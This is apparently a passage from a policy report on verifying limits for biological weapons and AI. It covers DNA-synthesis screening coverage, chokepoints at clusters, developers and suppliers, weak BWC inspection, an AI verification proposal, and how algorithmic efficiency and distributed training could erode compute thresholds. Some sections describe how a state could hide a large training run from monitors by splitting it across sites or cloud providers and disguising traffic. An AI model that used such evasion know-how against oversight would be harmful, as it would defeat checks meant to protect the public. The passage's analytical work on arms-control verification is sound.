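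IFP supports its argument with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracking stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. This shows that hidden protection can deter, but it fits the model badly, since IFP also finds that screening by a small share of suppliers achieves almost nothing. The difference is probably that a professional thief steals many cars and will eventually take one with a transmitter, while someone who wants a dangerous sequence may need to succeed only once.

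IFP's 80% target also counts companies, each with the same weight. The IGSC's 80% is a share of capacity, so it does not show that the industry has already met the target. The IBBIS map would put the share of companies that screen at about 10%, counting only publicly identifiable screening. The true share is higher by an unknown amount.

The 80% target can't be met among the 200 makers of gene-length DNA without China. If every supplier outside China screened and none inside it did, coverage would be 67%. Reaching 80% would require about two-fifths of the Chinese suppliers to screen as well. New laws in the United States and the European Union alone would cover 36%, a level at which IFP's model predicts little benefit, though voluntary screening elsewhere would raise coverage.

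IFP gives the steps of the model but not the probabilities behind its curve, though it offers the model on request. Its authors also work for a funder of screening projects. The conclusion could still be right, and the simplified formula produces a curve of similar shape, but the 80% is better read as a sensible goal than as a measurement.

### When verification shows buyers where to go

The last column of the table shows a conflict between screening and checking. With 80% coverage, a buyer who has an even chance of knowing a supplier that doesn't screen succeeds 72% of the time, about as often as a buyer with no such knowledge at 50% coverage. IFP calls buyers' lack of this knowledge "strategic ambiguity" and makes it one of its goals. It advises against publishing lists of suppliers that screen, because anyone could use them to work out which companies to approach.

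Rules based on certification tend to reveal which suppliers comply. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers advertised their compliance. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* is a public statement of compliance, and Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron's *sequence screening* includes a similar statement and mentions the company's IGSC membership. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* helped researchers comply by linking to a list of suppliers that had attested. NSTM-6 has the same difficulty. Thousands of grant-holders and their universities' purchasing offices must be able to find out which suppliers are certified, so that information will not stay secret for long.

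Suppliers missing from a list of certified companies may still screen voluntarily, so a buyer who approaches one takes a risk. But as more suppliers become certified, the list of those without a certificate becomes shorter and more informative. The conflict disappears only if every supplier screens (bottom row of the table). A law that covers every supplier in a country comes closest to this, because a buyer then has to assume that any company there may check the order. IFP favours national mandates partly for this reason.

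International verification makes the problem harder. A state that suspects another of tolerating careless suppliers will want their names, since it can't request a remedy if it knows only the average result. A verifier could give the names only to the government responsible, set a deadline for fixing the failures and tell the other parties how many suppliers had failed. The other parties would then have to trust the verifier, or send their own test orders and keep the results private. Confidential reporting would keep the names from terrorists looking for a supplier to use, but not from the government responsible, whose own compliance may be in doubt.

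## Whether AI rules would be more verifiable than the Biological Weapons Convention

Inspectors could check many of the proposed rules on computing clusters and DNA suppliers more easily than the Convention's ban on weapons. But they would learn less about whether anyone is making weapons, so the value of these checks depends on who the weapon-maker is and whether rival governments would let inspectors in.

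### Laboratories and the three AI chokepoints

| Question | Laboratories | Computing clusters | Frontier developers | DNA suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the step necessary? | Always | Only for training a new frontier model | No. Some users benefit, but others can manage without | For most designed or rebuilt agents, unless the maker owns a synthesizer |
| Is it in few hands? | No. Thousands of sites in many countries | Yes. Five companies own 71% of capacity | Yes. About a dozen companies | Fairly few. About 200 companies make genes |
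| Can an inspector recognise a breach? | Rarely, because the ban depends on purpose | Yes for a missing chip, not yet reliably for a hidden run | Partly. Tests can prove an ability but not its absence | Usually. A test order shows whether a supplier screens |
| What secrets does inspection expose? | Production strains and gaps in biodefence | Models, users' data and perhaps military work | Model weights, which are valuable and easy to copy | Mostly customers' unannounced products |
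| Does detection come in time? | Seldom. A culture can regrow within days | Only with continuous monitoring, since the largest site could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in two days | Yes, if testing comes before release | Yes, if screening comes before shipment |

Laboratories do best on the question of necessity and worst on most of the others. The pattern is nearly reversed for computing clusters. DNA suppliers don't do very badly on any question, which makes them the most promising of the four for a rule that governments want to enforce soon.

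The invented figures from earlier sections give a rough idea of what necessity is worth. Forty visits had an 80% chance of detecting a breach among 40 clusters and a 0.1% chance among 10,000 laboratories. To find a weapons programme, inspectors also need the programme to break the rule they are checking:

chance of finding the programme = chance that it breaks the rule × chance that inspectors detect the breach

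Every weapons programme breaks the Convention, so the chance of detecting one through laboratory visits stays at 0.1%. Visits to clusters would detect more programmes if more than one programme in 800 involved an undeclared training run. If governments paid for a visit to every laboratory, the chance of detection there would rise to 25%, and cluster visits would detect more only if nearly one programme in three involved such a run.

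Nobody knows what share of biological weapons programmes would involve large AI training runs. The Soviet and Iraqi programmes used no AI models, and a government that knows computing clusters are inspected has a reason to avoid large runs. Inspectors who detected an undeclared run would also have to find out what it was for, and the developer would more likely be hiding a product from competitors than working on a weapon.

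### Comparing like with like

Part of the difference in verifiability comes from how the rules are worded, since the Convention bans a purpose and most of the AI proposals regulate an input. Either kind of rule could apply to biology or AI.

| | Rule on an input | Ban on a purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | No undeclared fermenter above a stated size. An inspector can measure the vessel, but many companies make and own them | No biological agents for weapons, as in the Convention. An inspector has to judge intent |
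| AI | No undeclared training run above a stated size. Few factories make the chips, so a verifier can trace them | No model for designing weapons. An inspector has to tell vaccine research from weapons research |

A ban on AI models for weapons would be about as hard to verify as the Biological Weapons Convention. AI rules would be easier to verify only if they covered inputs such as chips, because chip factories are far rarer than fermenters. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, notes that earlier efforts to control biological weapons even considered restrictions on breweries.

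The draft protocol that the United States rejected in 2001 is a fairer comparison for AI rules than the Convention itself, because it would have required states to declare certain facilities. Inspectors could have shown that a state had failed to declare a vaccine plant without judging anyone's intentions. The United States objected that a violator would leave the illegal site out of its declaration. That objection applies equally to computing clusters, although a large cluster is easier to find than a hidden fermentation plant.

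The comparison is also uneven because the Soviet Union and Iraq tried to deceive biological inspectors, with some success, while researchers have tested methods for monitoring clusters only on a small scale and with willing participants. Some of the more favourable answers in the first table would therefore probably get worse against a hostile state.

### A small group and a state programme

Two hypothetical cases show where each check would help. In the first, a small group making a biological weapon asks a commercial AI model for advice and buys DNA from a supplier. In the second, a government makes one with its own chips, AI models and DNA synthesizers.

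| Check | What it could reveal about the small group, and when | What it could reveal about the state programme, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Computing clusters | Nothing. The developer trained the model lawfully before the group used it | A large undeclared run, while it is under way. Nothing if the state uses a small or existing model |
| Frontier developers | Suspicious requests, perhaps months before the group has any material | Nothing, unless its scientists use a foreign company's model |
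| DNA suppliers | A dangerous order, before shipment | Nothing from its own synthesizers. Foreign sellers' records might raise questions later |
| Laboratories | Nothing, unless a tip brings the police | A suspicious site, if inspectors gain access. Otherwise perhaps a defector, years later |

The developer has the first chance to notice the group. Its software may block a request, or its staff may close the account, but a few questions about a virus seldom show what someone intends. The DNA supplier sees the requested sequence, a name and a delivery address together, which is stronger evidence. Under NSTM-6, the American screening policy of November 2026, the company that runs the screening software would also report a flagged order to the authorities.

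Suppose the developer's checks stop 30% of such groups. In the earlier model of DNA buyers, screening by 80% of suppliers stopped 56% of those who didn't know which suppliers screen. If the two checks work independently, together they stop

1 − (0.70 × 0.44) = 69%

If only 10% of suppliers screen orders, the combined figure falls to about 34%. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computer avoids the developer's checks, so the figure is 56% at the higher level of screening and 5% at the lower. The 30% is invented. The combined figures are also likely to be somewhat high, because a group careful enough to mislead a developer will probably be careful with suppliers too.

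Many groups that pass both checks would still fail in the laboratory, as more than nine in ten beginners did in the 2025 trial. If a group succeeded, investigators would have to work backwards from the outbreak. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American policy group, has warned that AI could help design agents that existing methods could not trace to their makers. Order records and usage logs would then be among the few ways to identify those makers.

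The state programme can avoid nearly all of this. The 32,000 chips in the earlier example equal about three weeks of Huawei's shipments in late 2025, so a Chinese or foreign military customer that wanted a new frontier model might not need smugglers. A registry that tracked chips from the factory onward could expose the diversion, but only if the state hosting the factory let outsiders check it.

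The programme may not need a new frontier model. Its scientists could adapt an open-weight model or train a specialised biological model on a few hundred chips in an ordinary university computing centre. They could make DNA on machines that the government owns and could modify. The remaining work happens in laboratories, where verification would be as difficult as it is under the Convention.

The AI checks are therefore most useful against people whom the police could arrest, and least useful against governments, which are the main concern of a treaty. They could still hinder a government, because a programme that has to avoid commercial models and DNA suppliers needs more staff, more equipment and its own software. Any of the extra staff could defect, and the extra purchases may leave records with foreign sellers. These burdens would be a modest obstacle to a rich state and a larger one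 to a poor state that depends on imports.

### Using the same chokepoints under the Convention

The Convention allows its parties to use DNA suppliers as a chokepoint. Article IV already requires national measures to prevent biological weapons, and a law requiring suppliers to screen orders would be one. According to NTI, the Convention's Working Group is due to make recommendations to the 2027 review conference on seven subjects, including national implementation. The conference could agree that Article IV calls for mandatory screening, and parties could describe their screening laws in the reports they already exchange each year.

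Such an agreement would be a political commitment unless the parties amended the treaty, and it would leave each government to check its own suppliers. To make it verifiable, the parties would have to allow foreign test orders or let outsiders see the screening records. Neither step requires access to a laboratory, so a government that refuses laboratory inspections might accept either step.

Suppliers' records could also help with investigations. Any party could ask another for an explanation under Article V, citing records like those that exposed Iraq's programme, and foreign sellers could share these records without the suspect's permission. But the UN inspectors in Iraq could also enter the sites. If a party to the Convention receives an unconvincing answer, it can only go to the Security Council, where it risks a veto.

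Computing clusters fit the Convention less well than DNA screening does, because most large training runs have nothing to do with biology. Governments would be unlikely to accept a general limit on training runs under a biological weapons treaty, so monitoring clusters would need a separate agreement. DNA screening could be covered by the Convention, an AI agreement or both.

### The American proposal for an AI verification system

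In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust." He was proposing to use AI to check biology, not to check AI itself. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, written after the Working Group's session that December, described the details as still sparse. The United States does not appear to have published a technical design since.

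The article suggests that such a system could translate the parties' annual reports, compare them with those from earlier years and point out omissions. It could also search scientific papers, patents, budgets and procurement notices for changes worth asking about, such as a laboratory that suddenly stops publishing. If governments agreed to a visit, AI could help inspectors plan it from satellite pictures. After an outbreak, AI could help scientists work out whether it was natural.

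The available data would limit the use of AI to monitor compliance with the convention. In 2025, 113 of the 189 parties submitted reports (CBW Events gives a slightly higher count), and 74 of them restricted access to theirs. Only 39 parties, about one in five, made their reports public. Other governments can read the restricted reports, but if a system learned only from public data, most of its flags would fall on countries that publish a lot. A state with something to hide could also plant false information for the software to find.

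Georgetown Security Studies Review therefore recommends treating the results as leads for human analysts. If the system flagged a state, that state would receive the reasons and have time to reply in writing before any formal consultation. The article proposes a voluntary one-year trial using only off-site information, judged partly by whether the annual reports became more complete. Who would run the system is unresolved, and many governments would distrust one owned by the United States or a single company.

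Better analysis cannot replace a right of access. Suppose AI narrowed the 10,000 laboratories in the earlier example to a list of 400, with an even chance that the guilty one was on it. Forty visits to laboratories on the list would have a 1.25% chance of detecting the breach:

0.5 × 0.25 × 40/400 = 1.25%

That is more than 12 times the original 0.1%. But the Biological Weapons Convention provides for no inspection visits, so the 40 in the formula becomes zero, which makes the result zero however good the list is. The chemical weapons treaty does allow inspections. Wasil and colleagues note that a challenge inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification and that the inspected state cannot refuse it.

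Analysis can still help governments that have no right of access decide which questions to ask and where to point their own satellites, but it cannot oblige anyone to answer. In the Working Group in August 2026, the United States questioned whether new measures should be legally binding, which is also hard to reconcile with the American proposal.

### When better monitoring exposes more

A state that accepts inspection will still try to limit what the inspectors learn, and AI makes those limits harder to set. Daley argued in August 2026 that software that could detect a forbidden training run could also extract secrets from data that look harmless. Regular reports on chip use might show how often a company runs experiments. Records of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing supply would be in a crisis. A rival could also store the data and reanalyse them years later with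 better software.

Fear of this kind of spying leads the inspected state to hand over less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Politicians and officials who dislike the agreement can use that uncertainty to demand stricter proof, which requires more access and makes the inspected state more afraid of spying. Daley thinks improvements in AI speed up this cycle because they make both detection and spying easier.

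His historical example is the early 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had proposed three inspections a year, and the United States was asking for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could live with, rather than the results of scientific calculation, and the Soviet Union had to consider that each additional inspection was an opportunity for espionage. The two sides also disagreed about procedures. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

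Opponents of a full ban also pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how practical it would be on a large scale, so opponents could assume it was easy and supporters could assume it was hard. Daley expects similar arguments over how a state might hide a training run.

A formula can give the sample size needed for a chosen chance of detecting missing chips, but governments have to decide what chance is enough. In the earlier example of 32,000 missing chips, a sample of about 1,400 gave a 95% chance of detection. A 99% chance would take about 2,200, and a 99.9% chance about 3,200. Stricter standards add little risk here because the extra serial numbers reveal little. They become more dangerous when inspectors want network traffic or details of the training itself, and Daley's cycle is most likely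 to start there.

Daley proposes several ways to slow the cycle, though he does not think anyone can stop it.

- Monitoring systems should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. He calls this "filterability".
- Specialists whom both sides trust should test possible methods of cheating, using assumptions agreed in advance. They would publish their conclusions and the range of uncertainty but keep the methods secret.
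- Government agencies, AI companies, chip-makers and independent scientists should try out monitoring equipment before treaty positions harden.
- The agreement should provide for monitoring during a training run, quick challenges and penalties that increase with the seriousness of a breach.

Some evidence supports the first and third proposals. Daley cites research that measured and reduced information leakage in six limited verification tasks, though not against a hostile state. An international group of scientists developed methods that later became part of the system for verifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but this took two decades, and AI governance can hardly wait that long.

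The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues had proposed a year earlier would partly provide filterability, because the verifier would never receive the files. But the number and timing of the cryptographic commitments could still reveal how often a company starts new work, which is the kind of leak that worries Daley.

His argument shows that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach, but not that it usually will. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, AI could reduce the access a state needs to achieve the minimum level of monitoring, but it could also make any given amount of access more revealing. The room for agreement shrinks only if the second effect is larger, and nobody has measured either. On Coe and Vaynman's account, the satellites of the 1970s had only the first effect.

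The cycle should also be weaker for DNA suppliers than for clusters, because a test order reveals nothing about other customers. Fear of exposure limited what states would accept for biological laboratories long before AI. Software that analyzes the annual reports more closely could lead more governments to restrict those reports.

Daley assumes that the United States and China each want warning of what the other is doing. He accepts that a country with a large lead might prefer secrecy. Lewis doubts that the two countries share this interest at present, and warns that China might enter negotiations to slow American progress. He writes that China used to propose thresholds in conventional arms talks that covered American weapons but not its own. A limit on training compute could invite the same tactic, because American companies own most of the largest clusters.

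### How verification scores compare across 31 agreements

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification, using a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. The score combines the number of verification mechanisms, the depth of access, whether inspections start automatically, how many stages of a weapon's life they cover, the independence of the inspectors, and provisions for each side to use its own satellites and sensors.

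| Agreement | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | American and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons | 58.69 |
| New START | American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles | 53.74 |
| JCPOA | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.82 |
| Open Skies | Observation flights over members' territory | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological and toxin weapons | 18.82 |
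| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average than those on less dangerous ones. The Convention scores close to the bottom even though it deals with some of the most dangerous weapons, while Open Skies scores higher than the danger of its weapons would predict. Wan and colleagues conclude that the politics of the negotiations explains such exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand as much access as they gave, while agreements with many parties tended to have weaker verification even when the weapons were equally dangerous.

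The scores are a rough guide. The work came out of an event in April 2026 at which about 60 people worked with the database for two days. Wan and colleagues chose the weights, giving the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, and users can change the weights in their online tool. The score does not measure how well inspections work in practice. The Convention gets almost 19 points although it has no inspectors, while the Antarctic Treaty gets fewer even though it lets observers from qualifying parties enter any station at any time.

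The political explanation is plausible, but Wan and colleagues infer it from the exceptions and do not measure political conditions separately. It also fits the JCPOA poorly. Wan and colleagues attribute the agreement's high score to "political symmetry", yet only Iran opened its nuclear sites, in return for sanctions relief.

Rules on frontier AI could also need fewer parties than the Convention, which is an advantage if the number of parties matters as much as Wan and colleagues believe. The United States and China could cover eleven of the twelve frontier developers in the looser count without anyone else's consent, whereas the Convention's Working Group needs consensus among all participating parties. Agreement on DNA suppliers would need more countries, because the United States and China have about 58% of the companies that make gene-length DNA, short of the 80% that IFP recommends.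 However, Lewis expects that Russia, Europe and perhaps India would want to join talks on AI, and that each new participant would make agreement harder.

The highest-scoring agreements broke down despite thorough verification. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States left the JCPOA in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Russia halted inspections under New START in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the parties did not renew the treaty. A government that had accepted inspections at a data centre could end them just as easily.

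### What states have agreed on AI

As of late November 2026, no known agreement on AI between the United States and China required verification. In September, the two governments announced that they would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage mentions inspections or data on chips. A first exchange had already taken place during September's trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

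The next exchange was due in November, when Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said beforehand that the two sides wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and warn each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Shared testing methods could help a future verifier, because inspectors from both countries would at least agree on what a result means.

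After the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent described a further understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no major operation should begin without a human involved. He said it would not affect competition between the two countries. Days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

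No written statement from the talks included the understanding on military decisions, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Monitoring would be difficult because the same computers can run with or without an officer's approval, and a government could change the procedure in minutes during a war.

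The Council of Europe opened a broader treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Its parties must set up domestic oversight and report on how they carry out the treaty, but it creates no international inspectorate and does not cover national defence.

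## How long the chokepoints will last

An AI agreement with inspections would probably take years to negotiate, and all three chokepoints could weaken in the meantime. Frontier developers are the weakest chokepoint, because other companies publish comparable models within months. The largest training runs may stay visible into the 2030s, but a capability that needs a large cluster today will need a much smaller one within a few years. The DNA supplier chokepoint seems to be weakening more slowly, and benchtop synthesizers are still rare enough for governments to act before they spread.

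### Training the same model with less computation

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations each year. In a 2024 study, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of about 3 each year between 2012 and 2023. According to Epoch AI's summary of the study, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, growth in computing power still contributed more to progress than gains in efficiency did.

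Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6 times a year. They used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and assumed that

C = k log F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, k measures how much additional computation helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of exp(Δb/k). With Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, the factor is about 6.

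The weak point is k, the yearly improvement factor, which could be estimated from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Llama 2 gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Including statistical error, the range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. The post measures how quickly the smallest training run that reached a given score on a general index of AI capability shrank between 2023 and 2025. The median improvement across scores was 16 times a year and a weighted average was about 60. Results for individual scores ranged from 2 to about 30,000, and some rested on only two models. A commenter argued that two inefficient models had inflated the result. When the researcher left them out, the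 average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16.

These figures differ partly because the 2024 study covers only pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, while the MIRI figure also includes later stages and measures how fast followers catch up. Once one company has reached a capability, others know it is possible and can train smaller models on the answers of the first company's model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the computation used to train the larger model.

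Gains in efficiency also depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. In small runs, the innovations they tested and those they found in other research explained less than a 100-fold gain. Much of the rest appears only in larger runs. Epoch AI describes one comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates that efficiency grows only 1.6-fold a year when the data and the size of the model stay the same.

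The rate at which followers catch up matters most to a verifier, because a violator can be a follower. The commenter who criticised MIRI's method agreed that 3 times a year is too low for this purpose. But benchmark scores exaggerate the gains if developers train models to do well on popular tests, and a violator limited to small training runs would miss the gains that appear only in large ones. Anson Ho's best guess in early 2026 was 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

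### A large run three years later

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ operations today. The table shows what it would take after three years at different rates of change, using the chip-count formula from the section on clusters and the same 90-day period.

| Improvement a year | Basis | Operations needed | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Today | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 1.6 times | Fixed data and model size | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 7,800 | 11 MW |
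| 3 times | 2024 study | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 1.7 MW |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 | 0.2 MW |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 2.4 × 10²² | 8 | 11 kW |

At 60 times a year, a single chip could finish the run in two weeks. That is a reason to doubt that such a rate can last three years, but even at the 2024 study's rate, a search for large buildings would fail. Inspections of registered chips would also become much harder. To have a 95% chance of noticing 1,200 chips missing from a stock of 15 million, inspectors would have to check about 37,000, compared with 1,400 if 32,000 were missing. If 150 were missing, they would have to check about 300,000.

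A violator willing to train for longer would need even fewer chips. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. A nine-month run would take 400 chips instead of 1,200, or 50 instead of 150.

Governments could lower the threshold as efficiency improves. If efficiency tripled every year, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to fall below the EU's 10²⁵ within three years to keep up. If efficiency improved sixfold every year, the threshold would have to fall below the amount of computation used to train Evo 2 in the same period, and the rule would then apply to university research groups as well as frontier developers.

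### The frontier keeps growing

The usual reply is that developers use the savings to train more capable models rather than to build smaller clusters. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run in its estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and newer models may have taken more. After three more years of growth at that pace, the largest runs would take about 6 × 10²⁸ operations. Finishing such a run in 90 days would require 20 million H100s, more than all the AI chips that manufacturers had delivered by late 2025. Newer chips and longer runs would reduce that number, but the site would still be enormous.

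How long a capability stays visible depends on how far the run that first produced it exceeded the threshold:

years visible = log(F/T) / log(r)

Here F is the size of that first run, T is the threshold, and r is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. A capability that first took 5 × 10²⁶ operations stays above a threshold of 10²⁶ for about a year and a half if efficiency triples each year, or 11 months if it improves sixfold. One that first takes 6 × 10²⁸ stays above it for almost six years at the slower rate, or three and a half at the faster one. The newest capabilities can therefore stay above the threshold for some time while older ones fall below it.

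Growth at the frontier helps against biological weapons only if the dangerous capability is one that models don't yet have. In early 2025, AI models were already outscoring most expert virologists on written laboratory questions. If that is enough to help a weapon-maker, further growth doesn't bring the capability back within inspectors' reach. But if a state's weapons scientists would gain little from anything less than a much stronger future model, inspectors would have a good chance of seeing someone train it.

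Growth in training compute may also slow. Longer training runs have accounted for about a third of that growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach the nine-month limit around 2027. Developers would then have to add chips faster or accept slower growth. Adding chips faster would make their clusters easier to see, while slower growth would shorten the time each new capability stays above the threshold.

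A fixed limit on the size of training runs would not stop capability from rising either. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms and data alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year on their scale, compared with 0.55 for frontier models overall. By that estimate, a perfectly enforced limit would roughly halve the pace of progress, though the uncertainty about k affects this result too.

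### Training across many sites

In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different parts of the data and combine their results after every step. This requires fast connections, so developers put the chips in one place. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years.

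Newer methods let each site work alone for longer. In one, called DiLoCo, a site can complete up to 500 training steps before it exchanges results with the others, with only a small loss of quality. Developers can also compress the results by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest changes. The loss of quality grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight reduces performance about as much as losing a third of the computation.

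A government could use these methods to hide a large run. Splitting the 32,000-chip example among eight sites would take about 48,000 chips, or 6,000 per site, to make up for the loss. Each site would draw about 8 megawatts instead of 45, and the extra chips would cost about $480 million. The smaller buildings would be harder to find, but the missing chips would be easier to notice, since inspectors would need to check only about 940 registered chips instead of 1,400. This is another reason to track chips rather than buildings. Scher and Thiergart add that several sites of about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

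A company could also divide a training run among several cloud providers so that no provider sees enough of it to report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting up cash deposits to avoid bank reporting rules. Providers could look for the traffic between sites, but only if they shared information. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that the sites training one model, INTELLECT-1, exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, and that an operator could lengthen the interval to disguise the pattern. The paper describes the likelihood of anyone trying this as uncertain.

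The best public evidence comes from groups that train models over the internet on computers belonging to volunteers or small companies. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, the largest trained this way at the time, that anyone could help to train. It scored competitively with models trained at a similar scale in ordinary data centres, although differences in data and training methods make the comparison rough. *Agora* (2026), from the company Pluralis Research, reports on a smaller model, with 8.6 billion parameters, trained for 40 days on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. By the usual rule of thumb, that run used about 2.6 × 10²² operations, roughly a four-thousandth of the example run. Its hardware is more concerning than its scale, because a registry of AI chips would probably leave out consumer cards.

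Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth of the computation of frontier runs. Their computation had been growing by a factor of about 20 a year, compared with 5 at the frontier. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely before 2030 because the organisers would struggle to assemble enough computers. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have completed a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days.

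More efficient training makes volunteer networks more useful even if they never catch up with the frontier, so a large gap between the two is only partly reassuring. The network that trained Covenant-72B was already performing 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second in late 2025. If training efficiency tripled every year for three years, that network could complete the example run in about seven weeks, assuming that working over the internet did not reduce quality.

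*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that frontier training could become less visible within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. It also cites a more sceptical argument by Mueller, who regards AI computation as ordinary distributed computing and thinks governing it would require unrealistic control over computers everywhere. That objection is strong against a rule covering every capable model but weaker against a rule on the largest runs, since companies that can afford an efficient data centre have little reason to train over the internet. A state under inspection does have a reason, and it could use better connections and more uniform equipment than volunteers have.

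### Capability gained after training

A rule on training runs can also fail to cover improvements that developers make afterwards. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, often do better when they use more computation. Daley argues that this extra computation can add new capabilities without a new training run.

According to a comment on the MIRI post, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41 on a general index when it answered directly and 50 when it reasoned first. Some of that gain depended on additional training that taught the model to reason. This training may be easier to hide than the original run, because much of it consists of having the model attempt problems and scoring the attempts, which separate computers can do with little communication. Epoch AI reports that the INTELLECT-2 project used more than 800 machines over the internet for this kind of training.

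Serving millions of users still takes large clusters, so inspectors could detect mass deployment. A weapons institute would have only a few users, and its chip use could go unnoticed in an ordinary computing centre. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside a closely monitored data centre, where inspectors could check how people use it. That could work for a frontier model that a state has declared and whose weights are secret, but not for one that anyone can download.

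### Chips from outside the supply chain

Counting chips at the factory works only if the verifier can count them at every factory. Huawei's market share is small, but by late 2025 its output was already enough for several runs like the example each quarter.

A new Chinese supply of chips would undermine American export controls more than it would a treaty. If China were a party, inspectors could register Huawei's chips as they left the factory, as they would Nvidia's. The registry would fail if a factory stayed secret or its government refused to join. Either would be difficult as long as every advanced production line needs machines from ASML. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of ASML's most advanced type of machine, but it had not yet produced working chips. Once other companies can supply such machines, the verifier will have more sales to track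 and may get less cooperation from the sellers.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. On Ho and colleagues' scale, frontier models improve in a year by about as much as GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5, so a four-month lag is about a third of that improvement.

Negotiations take much longer than the four months by which downloadable models trail closed ones. The Biological Weapons Convention's Working Group, set up in 2022, has yet to agree on a report. Suppose governments decide that a new closed model is dangerous and spend three years negotiating inspections of its developer. If the lag stays at four months, anyone will have been able to download an equally capable model for two years and eight months by the time the rules take effect. Rules for today's models would therefore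 come too late, and negotiators would have to write them for capabilities that no model has yet.

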